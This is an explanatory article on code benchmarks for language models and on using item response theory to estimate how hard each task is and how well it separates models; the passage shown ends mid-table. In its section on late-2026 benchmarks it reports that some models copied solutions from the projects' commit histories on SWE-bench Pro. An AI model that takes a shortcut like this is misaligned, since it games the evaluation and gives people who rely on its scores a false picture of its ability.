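# Using Task Difficulty and Discrimination to Choose and Generate Coding Tests for Language Models

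## Code benchmarks, single scores and item response theory

A code benchmark is a published set of programming tasks used to measure how well language models (AI systems that read and produce text, including code) write software. Each model attempts every task, a computer tests the resulting programs, and the model's score is the share of tasks it solves. Leaderboards rank models by this score.

Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models developed in educational testing, is another way to analyze the same results. The models use the full record of who solved which question to estimate how able each test-taker is, how hard each question is, and how sharply each question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Researchers have fitted these models to AI systems since the 2010s, and more recently to systems that write code.

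### Scoring a coding task

OpenAI released the benchmark HumanEval in 2021, and its way of scoring is still in use. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes its 164 short tasks, which were written by hand because the models' training data already held solutions to many published problems. Each prompt gives the opening line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do, usually with an example. One prompt asks for the sum of all odd numbers in even positions of a list, and gives the example that the list 5, 8, 7, 1 should return 12. The model writes the rest of the function, and a computer runs it against unit tests, which call the function with a known input and compare the output with the right answer. The code runs in a sealed environment in case it does damage. Each task has 7.7 tests on average, and the prompt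 does not include them. A function counts as correct only if it passes every test, with no partial credit.

An older method compared the model's program with a reference solution word by word, but two correct programs can look nothing alike. Chen and colleagues computed BLEU, a standard measure of textual similarity, for correct and incorrect programs on the same task, and the two sets of scores overlapped heavily.

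Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can yield a correct program on one attempt and a broken one on the next. The usual measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues drew n programs per task (they used 200), counted the number c that passed, and computed

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

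where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k programs out of n. The fraction is the share of such picks that contain no correct program. Take five programs of which two are correct, and k = 2. There are ten possible pairs, three of them without a correct program, so pass@2 is 0.7. (The tempting shortcut, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives 0.64 here. It is biased.) For k = 1 the formula shrinks to c/n, the plain share of attempts that pass.

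The benchmark score is the mean of these values over all tasks. OpenAI's Codex model had a pass@1 of 28.8% on HumanEval, and with 100 attempts per task it solved 70.2% of the tasks. Five years later, *CodeForge-MA* (2026), which describes a system for generating code in several languages, follows the same protocol and reports pass@1 as a simple average over the evaluation set.

All of this depends on the tests. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) describes HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with 80 times as many tests and with corrections to incorrect reference solutions. Almost every result dropped, pass@1 by up to 19.3% and pass@100 by up to 28.9%, because some of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong.

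An average score can also hide large differences between tasks. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval tasks that the largest Codex model had probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 of passing with one attempt. The mean of these probabilities is 0.36.

### From single functions to whole repositories

HumanEval tasks are small, with solutions averaging 11.5 lines. *ClassEval* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead asks models to write a class, which is a bundle of functions that share data and call each other. A typical task asks for a simulated vending machine that can take coins, sell products and restock. The benchmark's 100 tasks took about 500 hours of work to build and average 33.1 tests and 45.7 lines of solution code each. All 11 models tested did much worse than on HumanEval, and skill at single functions did not reliably predict skill at classes. *ClassEval-Pro* (2026) is a recent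 and harder successor. HumanEval and ClassEval tasks are both self-contained, in that the prompt holds what the model needs and the answer is one piece of code.

In agentic tasks, by contrast, the model works inside an existing software project, where it explores, runs code and edits files before submitting a result. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the best-known source of such tasks, *SWE-bench*, from GitHub, the site where many programmers keep their projects. They started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only candidates with at least one test that failed before and passed after, which left 2,294 tasks.

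SWE-bench gives a model the text of an issue and the whole codebase, which averages 438,000 lines. The human programmers' reference solution changes about 33 of those lines. A model resolves a task if, after its change, the fail-to-pass tests pass and the tests of existing functionality (a median of 51 per task) still pass. The score is the percentage of tasks resolved.

In the first experiments, a search program picked out files for the models, which wrote a change in a single step without exploring anything themselves. The best model of 2023 resolved 1.96% of the tasks. Agents came later. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) explains that a language model needs a scaffold to work as an agent. The scaffold is a framework of tools and standing instructions, often with a search system. A score on an agentic benchmark therefore measures the language model and its scaffold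 together, and a change to either can change the result.

SWE-bench now has several versions. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), which describes a software repair agent, uses SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that people checked for clear wording and reliable tests. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey, lists other versions for Java, for issues that include images, and for longer and harder work. As with HumanEval, each task is marked pass or fail and the results are averaged.

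### Equal scores, different tasks

Before they are averaged, the results form a table of models against tasks, called the response matrix. In the invented example below, 1 is a pass and 0 is a failure.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Model B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 60% |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
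| Model D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |

Models A and B tie at 60%, but the only task both solve is task 1, which every model solves. A is the better choice for a programmer whose work resembles tasks 2 and 3, and B for one whose work resembles tasks 4 and 5. Task 1 does not separate these four models. Task 5 has the lowest pass rate, but the only model that solves it is not the strongest, which is unusual for a hard task.

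A model with a lower score can solve many tasks that a higher-scoring model fails. In one SWE-bench experiment, Jimenez and colleagues gave the models exactly the files that the human fix had changed. Claude 2 resolved 110 tasks, and SWE-Llama 13b, a model the team had trained, resolved 91. Claude 2 resolved only 42% of the tasks that SWE-Llama resolved, or about 38, so SWE-Llama resolved about 53 tasks that Claude 2 did not.

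### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

IRT assumes that a single number, called ability and written θ (theta), can express how capable a test-taker is on the kind of question asked. Baker (2001) explains in *The Basics of Item Response Theory* that testers cannot measure ability directly and must infer it from answers. Each task has a difficulty on the same scale, written b, which is the ability at which a model succeeds half the time.

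The simplest version is the one-parameter or Rasch model, which takes its name from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives the chance of success P as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

where exp is the exponential function. Only the gap between ability and difficulty matters. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a chance of 0.5. One unit above, the chance is 0.73, and three units above, 0.95.

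In the Rasch model every task has an equally steep curve, so the chance of success climbs at the same rate as ability rises. The two-parameter model drops that restriction:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The new number a, the discrimination, sets how steeply the chance of success rises around θ = b, where the slope is a/4. Suppose a task has b = 0 and two models attempt it, one at θ = −1 and one at θ = 1. With a = 1, their chances of success are 0.27 and 0.73, so the weaker model will sometimes pass when the stronger one fails. With a = 3, the chances are 0.05 and 0.95, so a single attempt by each will usually show which is stronger.

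| Task | θ = −1 | θ = 0 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0, a = 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| b = 0, a = 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| b = 1, a = 1 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| b = 0, a = −1 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

The steep task in the second row separates models well only near its own difficulty. Models at θ = 2 and θ = 3 both have a chance above 0.99 of solving it, so it is close to useless for comparing two strong models. The task in the last row has negative discrimination, meaning that weaker models do better on it. This usually indicates that something is wrong with the task.

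Some item response models have more parameters. Hambleton and Jones (1993), in *Comparison of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory*, describe a third parameter for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, and note that free-response questions do not need it. Writing a program is a free response, so a parameter that caps the probability of success below 1 is perhaps more relevant to code. It allows for tasks that even the best test-taker may fail, which can happen when faulty tests reject correct programs.

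The Rasch model gives models A and B the same ability because, as Baker points out, everyone with the same number of correct answers on the same test gets the same ability. The best-fitting θ is the one at which the expected number of successes equals the actual number, so it doesn't matter which tasks a model solved. Under the two-parameter model, each success counts in proportion to the task's discrimination, a. If results from a larger group of models had put a at 1 for tasks 1 to 4 and at 0.5 for task 5, A's successes would add up to 3 and B's to 2.5, and A would get the higher ability even though B solved the harder task.

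Difficulty affects IRT scores when models attempt different tasks, because three successes on hard tasks then imply more ability than three on easy ones. When every model takes the same test, as on a fixed benchmark, difficulty alone cannot break a tie in total score, which surprises people who expect IRT to reward success on hard tasks. *Enhancing Classifier Evaluation* (2025) gives a similar invented example, with a guessing parameter included, in which three of five respondents have the same total score on five questions. The top IRT score went to someone who had missed the hardest question, ahead of someone who had answered it correctly.

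Perhaps B also has a skill that A lacks and that tasks 4 and 5 need. A single θ cannot represent this, so a one-ability model has to treat the pattern as chance. Hambleton and Jones call the assumption of a single common ability a strong one, less likely to hold in real data than the assumptions behind ordinary test scores. Models with several abilities exist, but they are not automatically better. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) tried them on six general benchmarks and got worse results than with one ability per benchmark.

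### Calibration and the relative scale

Estimating a task's difficulty and discrimination from the response matrix is called calibration. The test-takers' abilities are also unknown at the start, so a classic procedure described by Baker alternates between estimating the task parameters and the abilities. It begins with rough guesses for the abilities. Treating these as true, it finds the difficulty and discrimination that make each task's observed passes and failures most probable. It then treats those task values as true and finds the ability that makes each test-taker's results most probable. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

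Baker applies the Rasch model to an example with ten questions and 16 people, and gets difficulties between −2.37 and 2.06. One person who answered every question correctly had to be left out, because a higher ability always fits a perfect record better. Task 1 in the table above has the reverse problem. All four models solve it, so a lower difficulty always fits better. Recent studies mostly avoid this problem by using a prior, a starting assumption that extreme values are unlikely, as Hofmann and colleagues did with results from 102 language models.

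Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, analysed 12 models on 11 benchmarks, including HumanEval. They deliberately included some weak models because strong models alone would have solved most questions, making it hard to see how well the questions discriminate.

The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty leaves each gap θ − b unchanged, and doubling all abilities and difficulties while halving every discrimination leaves a(θ − b) unchanged. Every predicted chance of success stays the same, so the analyst cannot use the data to choose between these scales and has to fix one by convention. Baker's example sets the average difficulty to zero. Another common choice sets the average ability to zero and the standard deviation of ability to one, so that an ability of 1.2 means 1.2 standard deviations above the average of the group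 used for calibration.

A difficulty of 0.5 estimated from one group of models may not mean the same as 0.5 estimated from another, unless shared tasks or models link the two scales. Hambleton and Jones present independence from the sample as the main attraction of IRT, meaning that a person's ability should not depend on which questions the tester picked, and a question's difficulty should not depend on who answered it. This holds only to the extent that the IRT model fits the data, and only after the scales are aligned.

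Baker also warns that difficulty and discrimination describe the shape of a curve, but don't show whether a question is valid, meaning that it measures the skill it is meant to measure. A coding task with a misleading prompt can still have acceptable values for difficulty (b) and discrimination (a).

### From school tests to language models

The American psychometrician Frederic Lord set out the main idea in his doctoral thesis, published in 1952. A person's score is lower on a hard test and higher on an easy one, but their ability stays the same, so ability is the more basic quantity. Allen Birnbaum worked out the logistic formulas in technical reports of 1957 and 1958, and Rasch published his model in 1960. Large admissions and language tests such as the SAT, the GRE and the TOEFL now use these methods.

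Computer scientists working on language began using item response theory in the 2010s. *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (2021) traces this work back to a 2013 study by Hopkins and May, who used human judgments to rank machine translation systems. In *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016) calibrated test questions for language software. They used 180 pairs of sentences, and about 1,000 online workers answered each half of the set. For each pair, the workers judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The team kept 124 pairs after discarding those that fitted the model badly or did little to distinguish stronger from weaker respondents.

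A neural network tested on these questions had a higher ability estimate on the set where its accuracy was lower. It got 96.5% of the easier "follows from" pairs right, but its ability was −0.13, slightly below the average worker's, because people found those pairs easy too. It got only 87.9% of the easier contradictions right, but its ability on them was higher than that of about 94% of the workers.

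Calibration on people is expensive, and what is hard for a person may not be hard for a machine. In 2019, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues used the answers of machine learning systems instead. In 2021, Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues did this for a whole leaderboard in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, with 161 systems and 11,873 questions about short texts. Rankings made from small samples of questions agreed with each other better when they were based on IRT than when they were based on accuracy. The paper also let discrimination go negative to catch bad questions. The question with the most negative discrimination asked why demand for rentals had decreased, and its official answer was that demand for higher quality housing had increased.

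Researchers next applied IRT to code. *TaskEval* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2024) fitted IRT models to HumanEval+ and ClassEval, and Ge and colleagues fitted them to SWE-bench Verified and three other agentic benchmarks.

Researchers can use such estimates in three ways. They can describe a benchmark by profiling each task's difficulty, discrimination, topic and success rates, instead of reporting one figure for the whole set. They can also select tasks, so that a model attempts only those most informative about it. In adaptive testing, each next task depends on how the model has done so far. Finally, they can write new tasks, or have a language model write them, at difficulties where the benchmark has gaps.

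Some people doubt that estimating task difficulty and discrimination is worth the added complexity. The argument for fixed benchmarks is that every model takes the same test and anyone can check the score. Measuring, selecting or generating tasks requires estimates that do more than summarise old results. People disagree about whether a difficulty estimated on one group of models holds for the next, whether anyone can predict difficulty before a model has tried the task, and whether a task generated to meet a specification tests what it is supposed to test.

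## The case for fixed leaderboard benchmarks

Defenders of fixed benchmarks first argue that they are fair. If every model attempts the same tasks, no model can score higher because it drew easier ones, and nobody has to estimate difficulty to make scores comparable. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that tracks models' abilities on a public dashboard, also uses the same setup for every model, as described in its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. In adaptive testing, two models may share few tasks, so comparing them depends on accurate difficulty estimates.

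Anyone with the tasks and enough computing time can rerun a fixed benchmark. The research organization Epoch AI reruns SWE-bench Verified, and its *SWE-bench Verified* gives the details an outsider would need to do the same. Models get a few standard tools for running commands and editing files, but no network access. Epoch AI also deletes each project's later history so that models can't look up the human fix.

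In practice, different evaluators run slightly different sets of tasks. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 because they don't run reliably on its machines, while OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Leaving out 16 tasks could shift a score by at most 3.2 percentage points, but Epoch AI puts the difference for GPT-5 Mini at 0.1 points.

A fixed benchmark's score is a plain percentage that needs no statistical model. IRT estimates take more work and require more trust. When Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimated task difficulties for 25 benchmarks in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, they ran four checks on the response matrices before fitting an IRT model and three more on the result.

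A fixed list is also short enough for people to read. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) presents human checking as the point of this subset of SWE-bench. Three developers reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. When OpenAI later suspected that some of these were still faulty, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently. Outsiders can read the same tasks and disagree with OpenAI's judgments, which they can't do with the private benchmarks that companies now report alongside the public ones. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's "Expert-SWE (Internal)", on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1%. OpenAI disclosed nothing about what the benchmark contains or how it was checked.

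Finally, an unchanged set of tasks lets people compare this year's models with last year's, but only if the rest of the setup also stays the same. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold and token limits, and models did significantly better on the same tasks. Epoch AI reran the most important models and now leaves results from before the upgrade out of its main graph.

### Renewing the tasks from real repositories

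A drawback of publishing the tasks is that they and their solutions end up in training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test for this, in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over as many as 15 turns. For some tasks, each of the three models could reproduce the human fix or parts of the task text word for word. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given little more than a task's ID.

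One answer is to keep the format and change the tasks. LiveCodeBench keeps adding problems from programming contests and records their release dates, so a tester can pick problems newer than the model. For repository tasks, *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated pipeline much like SWE-bench's, but on a far larger scale.

The pipeline starts from 29.5 million GitHub pull requests. About 8.6 million of them include tests, and about 806,000 of those also link to an issue. Filters on each project's license, popularity and activity leave about 584,000. An AI agent then tries to install each project and run its tests, once per project. Where this works, the pipeline applies the same before-and-after check as SWE-bench, leaving 41,349 tasks.

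Three language models then read each issue, and all three must judge it clear enough to work from. The last step repeats the test runs three times and drops any task whose results change. The final collection has 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages from 3,617 repositories. Calls to the language model to install the projects cost roughly $1,900, and the builds took about 26,400 hours of machine time.

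None of these steps uses a task's difficulty or any model's results on it. A language model adds difficulty labels only later, for people who want to pick a subset of the collection, which is meant mainly for training. The tasks were still hard. When Badertdinov and colleagues ran seven models on 300 of them, single-attempt success rates ranged from 8.8% to 25.2%. Some of those failures come from faulty tests or missing information, so the figures overstate the difficulty somewhat. Still, a benchmark builder can get demanding tasks from real projects without estimating how hard each one is.

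Renewing a benchmark's tasks makes scores harder to compare over time. If next year's tasks are harder, a model's score drops even though the model is the same. To measure the change in difficulty, evaluators have to run the same models on both sets of tasks or keep some tasks in common.

### The main benchmarks in late 2026

Several of the best-known code benchmarks no longer distinguish between the strongest models, or have lost their backers. HumanEval is saturated, meaning the best models solve nearly all of it. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) puts their success rates above 95%.

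OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, citing leaked solutions and faulty tests. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before. Epoch AI still publishes results but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. Five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and retracted the recommendation. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings. The firm had found that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent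 of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Artificial Analysis switched to DeepSWE, which has 113 tasks in five languages. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that the tasks were vetted by human experts and come from private codebases, which lowers the risk of leaks. The firm's Coding Agent Index also uses Terminal-Bench v4.0 and SWE-Atlas-QnA. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 68% on DeepSWE, 56% on Terminal-Bench and 62% on SWE-Atlas-QnA (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so scores on all three could still rise. OpenAI's launch page for the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, also includes Terminal-Bench 4.0 among its headline results.

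Ganhotra sees a cycle in which developers adopt a static benchmark, scores approach the maximum, and a newer benchmark replaces it. He would keep leaderboards, but under the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail." Each score should come with the results of manual review, any unstated requirements in the tests, the checks for leaks, and, if the benchmark has a cleaner subset, a second score on that subset. This would help people judge a score, but it would not make a saturated benchmark useful again for comparing strong models.

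### Tasks that do not separate models

The main objection to a single score on a fixed set is that many of the tasks contribute nothing to the comparison. In *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025) ran six models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama-3.3-70B, on four benchmarks, with one attempt per task. The benchmarks were HumanEval, LiveCodeBench, MBPP (basic Python tasks) and BigCodeBench-Hard (tasks that often need outside software libraries).

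| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved by all six | Solved by none | Solved by some |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 113 | 1 | 50 |
| MBPP | 378 | 318 | 2 | 58 |
| LiveCodeBench | 175 | 43 | 35 | 97 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 148 | 14 | 76 | 58 |

Only the tasks in the last column separate these models. On the four benchmarks together they number 263 out of 865, or 30%.

A task that every model solves adds the same amount to every score, which makes the differences between models look small. On MBPP, the two best models each failed 9 tasks and the worst failed 32, a gap of 6 percentage points. On the 58 tasks that only some models solved, the best models scored 88% and the worst scored 48%. Leaving out the other 320 tasks would not change the order of the models, so including them mostly wastes computing time and gives the false impression that the models are nearly equal.

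The problem is more serious on BigCodeBench-Hard, because few tasks decide the ranking and some of them are doubtful. Llama-3.3-70B failed the most tasks on HumanEval and MBPP but the fewest on BigCodeBench-Hard, where it solved 47 to Claude Sonnet 4's 39. Sharifloo and colleagues examined the tasks that only Llama solved and found that it had often taken the prompt literally, while stronger models followed normal programming practice and failed a strict test.

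These counts describe six models at one time. A stronger model may well solve some of the 76 tasks that defeated all six, and those tasks would then help distinguish between models. With a single attempt per task, luck also affects the counts. A task that every model solves can still be useful to a buyer who cares more about whether a model handles routine work than about which model is best.

### The weighting hidden in an average score

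Sun and colleagues make a more general argument, which applies even when every task separates some models. They place each task at a point z on a difficulty scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). Write s(z) for a model's chance of success on tasks of difficulty z. The expected score on a benchmark of n tasks is then

score = [s(z₁) + s(z₂) + … + s(zₙ)] / n

Each of the n tasks has weight 1/n, so difficulty levels with many tasks count for more than levels with few. The average score therefore depends on how the tasks are distributed over difficulty as well as on the model.

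In an invented example, model A solves 95% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, while model B solves 85% and 50%. If four-fifths of a benchmark's tasks are easy, A wins by 82% to 78%. If half are easy, B wins by 67.5% to 62.5%, even though neither model has changed.

Judging whether a benchmark has the right mix of difficulties requires a target distribution, which is the mix the evaluator cares about. Sun and colleagues measure how far a benchmark is from its target with the 1-Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the tasks would have to move along the difficulty scale to match the target. When the benchmark and the target list the same number of difficulties, the best match comes from sorting both lists and pairing them in order. Suppose a benchmark has four tasks with difficulties of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and the target difficulties are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875.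 The tasks would have to move 0.025, 0.275, 0.425 and 0.475, so the distance is the average of these moves, 0.3.

The distance limits how misleading the benchmark can be about two models. Call the difference between their chances of success at a given difficulty the lead, and suppose that the lead never changes faster than L per unit of difficulty. Then

|average lead on the benchmark − average lead on the target| ≤ L × distance

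The proof pairs each benchmark task with the place on the target that it would move to. One model's lead over the other differs between the two places by at most L times the length of the move, and averaging over all the moves gives the bound. If one model's lead on the target is larger than L × distance, the benchmark ranks the two models in the same order as the target.

For HumanEval the distance is 0.148. If L were 0.5, the benchmark could distort the lead by at most 7.4 percentage points, so it could not reverse a true lead of 10 points but might reverse one of 5. L is unknown, and someone would have to estimate it for each pair of models.

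Scores also vary by chance. Sun and colleagues account for this with the term √(2 ln(2/δ) / (nk)), where n is the number of tasks, k is the number of attempts per task and δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. For HumanEval's 164 tasks, with one attempt at each and a 5% risk, the term is 21 points. With 32 attempts per task, it is about 4 points. Both are worst-case figures, but they suggest that chance can matter more than the mix of difficulties when comparing close scores on small benchmarks.

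### Gaps in the scale

The second problem concerns people who use a benchmark score to check whether training is improving a model. Sun and colleagues prove that the widest stretch of the difficulty scale with no task in it limits which improvements the benchmark can detect. If a model improves only within a band of difficulty no wider than this gap, the band may contain no tasks, in which case repeating the test will not reveal the improvement. A wider band must contain at least one task, so enough repeated attempts will eventually reveal the improvement.

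To apply both measures, Sun and colleagues estimated difficulties with the one-parameter (Rasch) model. For most benchmarks they used 12 language models of very different sizes, with up to 32 attempts at each task. For agentic benchmarks they took results from an existing leaderboard. Their target was an even spread of tasks over the whole scale. These are their figures for code:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Distance to an even spread | Largest gap | Five largest gaps together |
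|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 | 0.423 |
| MBPP+ | 378 | 0.163 | 0.049 | 0.214 |
| SWE-bench-Mini | 50 | 0.053 | 0.149 | 0.469 |

MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests, is the least evenly spread of the three but has no wide gap. SWE-bench-Mini, a subset of 50 tasks, is close to even, but it has so few tasks that its five largest gaps cover almost half the scale. HumanEval does badly on both measures. Its largest gap covers about a sixth of the scale, although it has more than three times as many tasks as SWE-bench-Mini. Of the 25 benchmarks, ten had a distance of at least 0.10 and eight had a gap of at least 0.10.

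This method assumes the Rasch model, under which the abler of two language models has the better chance on every task, so no mix of difficulties could reverse their expected order. Any gain in ability also raises the chance of success on every task, so a gap in task difficulty could not completely hide a gain. Reversals and hidden gains can happen only where real models depart from this assumption. They do to some extent; SWE-Llama, for example, solved dozens of tasks that the higher-scoring Claude 2 did not. But the bounds describe worst cases, and the table does not show how often leaderboards get the order wrong.

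### When uneven difficulty is acceptable

A defender of fixed benchmarks can reply that an uneven mix of difficulties is not a flaw if it matches the intended use. Sun and colleagues agree, and propose an even spread only as a default for when nobody knows which difficulties matter. They argue that if one model has a given average lead over the whole scale, but nobody knows where on the scale the lead lies, only an even spread is certain to preserve that lead. Any other mix could put too little weight on the tasks where the better model is ahead.

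People often know something about the intended use. A company whose programmers mostly ask for short routine functions has good reason to prefer a benchmark made up mostly of easy tasks, because an even spread of difficulty would give too much weight to problems they rarely meet.

Taking tasks from real repositories without estimating their difficulty probably doesn't give a representative sample of real work, because of how the tasks are filtered. In SWE-rebench V2, only about 7% of the candidates that reached the installation step became working tasks, largely because the agent could not set up most of the projects. Projects that are easy to install, with good tests and clearly written issues, may well have easier tasks than the rest.

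If a benchmark's publisher releases the results for each task, users can also reweight the tasks to suit their own purpose. A company could count the hard tasks double, for example. Reweighting keeps the fixed set and its checks, but it requires the difficulty estimates that a plain average avoids. It also can't help at difficulty levels where the benchmark has no tasks. Filling those gaps requires new tasks, which Sun and colleagues produce with BenchFill, a method in which a language model rewrites existing tasks.

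## The case for measuring each task separately

An evaluator needs to know how hard each task is before reweighting a benchmark or filling its gaps. Advocates of measuring tasks separately argue that the difficulty estimates are useful even if the benchmark never changes, because they can show what kind of work a model fails at and which tasks are probably faulty.

Tambon and colleagues developed a method for this called TaskEval. They posted the first version in 2024 as HardEval, which also generated new hard tasks, and revised it in October 2025. They tested GPT-3.5 and four small language models with about 7 billion parameters each (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts). Newer models have long since replaced these, so the method matters more than the particular values they reported.

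### A task and its wording

A benchmark usually has one prompt per task. If a model fails, a single prompt can't show whether the model is unable to write the program or the prompt was misleading. Tambon and colleagues wanted to measure the difficulty of the task itself, as independently as possible of the prompt's wording. Two of their examples show how much the results can differ.

In one ClassEval task, models have to write a function that writes a database query in SQL to find records in an age range. All the models passed with the original prompt, but over many rewordings the task had a difficulty of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the HumanEval+ task is_sorted, models have to check whether a list of numbers is in ascending order. All the models failed with the original prompt, but the difficulty was only 0.17, so they must usually have succeeded with other wordings. A leaderboard that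 used only the original prompts would make the SQL task look easy and is_sorted look impossible.

### From 18 prompts to one pass rate

TaskEval starts from the original description of a task and removes any examples. GPT-4 then writes versions with three levels of information and rewords each level six ways, which makes 18 prompts. Two of the researchers independently checked the prompts by hand to make sure the rewording had not changed the task.

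Each model writes five programs per prompt, with a setting that makes its choice of words fairly random. That gives 90 programs per task and model. As on HumanEval, a program counts as correct only if it passes every test. The model's result on the task is its pass rate:

pass rate = number of correct programs / 90

Tambon and colleagues used all 164 tasks in HumanEval+. They also sampled 200 of the roughly 400 methods (functions inside a class) in ClassEval, two from each class, and treated each method as a separate task. The prompt contains the outline of the class, and the model completes one method.

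The models tested were CodeLlama 7B, CodeGemma 7B, DeepSeek Coder 7B, MagiCoder 6.7B and GPT-3.5. The paper's abstract gives the number of models as eight, but its experiments use these five. GPT-4 was not tested, because it had written the prompts and might have had an advantage.

Measuring each task this way takes a lot of computing. One attempt at each HumanEval+ task requires 164 programs per model, while TaskEval's 90 attempts per task require 14,760. With ClassEval included, the five models wrote 163,800 programs. That is practical for short functions, but 90 attempts at each task would take far more computing on a benchmark like SWE-bench, where an agent may explore a whole codebase on every attempt.

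Tambon and colleagues combine the attempts at each task into one result, a bundle that educational testers call a testlet. It would be simpler to feed the 90 passes and failures into an ordinary IRT model as if they came from 90 different questions, but IRT assumes that once we know a test-taker's ability, its result on one question doesn't help us predict its result on another. Attempts at the same task break this assumption. For example, a model that hasn't learned what a Caesar cipher is will probably fail to write one however the prompt is worded.

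Combining results from different prompts into one pass rate loses information. Suppose a model writes 90 programs from 18 prompts, and 45 pass. Nine prompts may always work and nine never, or every prompt may work about half the time. The pass rate is 0.5 either way, but a user would want to know the difference, since rewording the request would help in the first case and trying again would help in the second.

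The pass rate also depends on the mix of prompts. Each level of information supplies a third of the programs, so a task that models can solve only with the fullest description gets a pass rate of about 0.33. If every prompt had the fullest description, the same task would look easy. Tambon and colleagues chose three levels based on what they observed, and don't expect prompts with even more information to change the results drastically. Even so, the estimated difficulty applies to the task under this particular set of prompts, much as a benchmark score applies to a model under a particular mix of tasks.

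### An IRT model for pass rates

The two-parameter model predicts a pass or a failure, but TaskEval's results are rates between 0 and 1. For data of this kind, Chen, Silva Filho and colleagues (2019), in *β³-IRT*, proposed a model in which ability θ and difficulty (here written δ) also lie between 0 and 1. If E is the expected pass rate, then

logit(E) = a × (logit(θ) − logit(δ))

where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), the logarithm of the odds. This is the two-parameter formula again, with ability and difficulty converted to log odds. When θ equals δ, the expected pass rate is 0.5, as before. The actual pass rate varies around E according to a beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1.

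The formula is easier to use with plain odds, x / (1 − x), because it then becomes

odds of E = (odds of θ / odds of δ)^a

Suppose a model with ability θ = 0.7 attempts a task with difficulty δ = 0.3 and discrimination a = 0.5. The odds are 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 for the ability and 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 for the difficulty, and their ratio is 5.44. Raising this ratio to the power 0.5 gives odds of 2.33, or an expected pass rate of 0.70. If a were 2 instead, the odds would be 29.6 and the expected pass rate 0.97.

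The slope of the curve at θ = δ is a / (4δ(1 − δ)), or about 0.60 in this example. Discrimination above 1 gives the usual S-shaped curve, while discrimination between 0 and 1 gives a curve that is steep at both ends and flatter in the middle. With δ = 0.5 and a = 0.5, raising ability from 0.1 to 0.9 increases the expected pass rate only from 0.25 to 0.75.

Chen, Silva Filho and colleagues tested β³-IRT on students' answers in 33 online courses. They compared it with an earlier model for continuous results, with a discrimination parameter added. That model's curves are always S-shaped. β³-IRT predicted held-back answers better on all 33 courses. About 46% of the questions had discriminations between −1 and 1, where β³-IRT's curve is not S-shaped.

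Because curves differ in steepness, the task with the higher difficulty is not harder for every model. Here are expected pass rates on two invented tasks:

| | θ = 0.4 | θ = 0.6 | θ = 0.8 |
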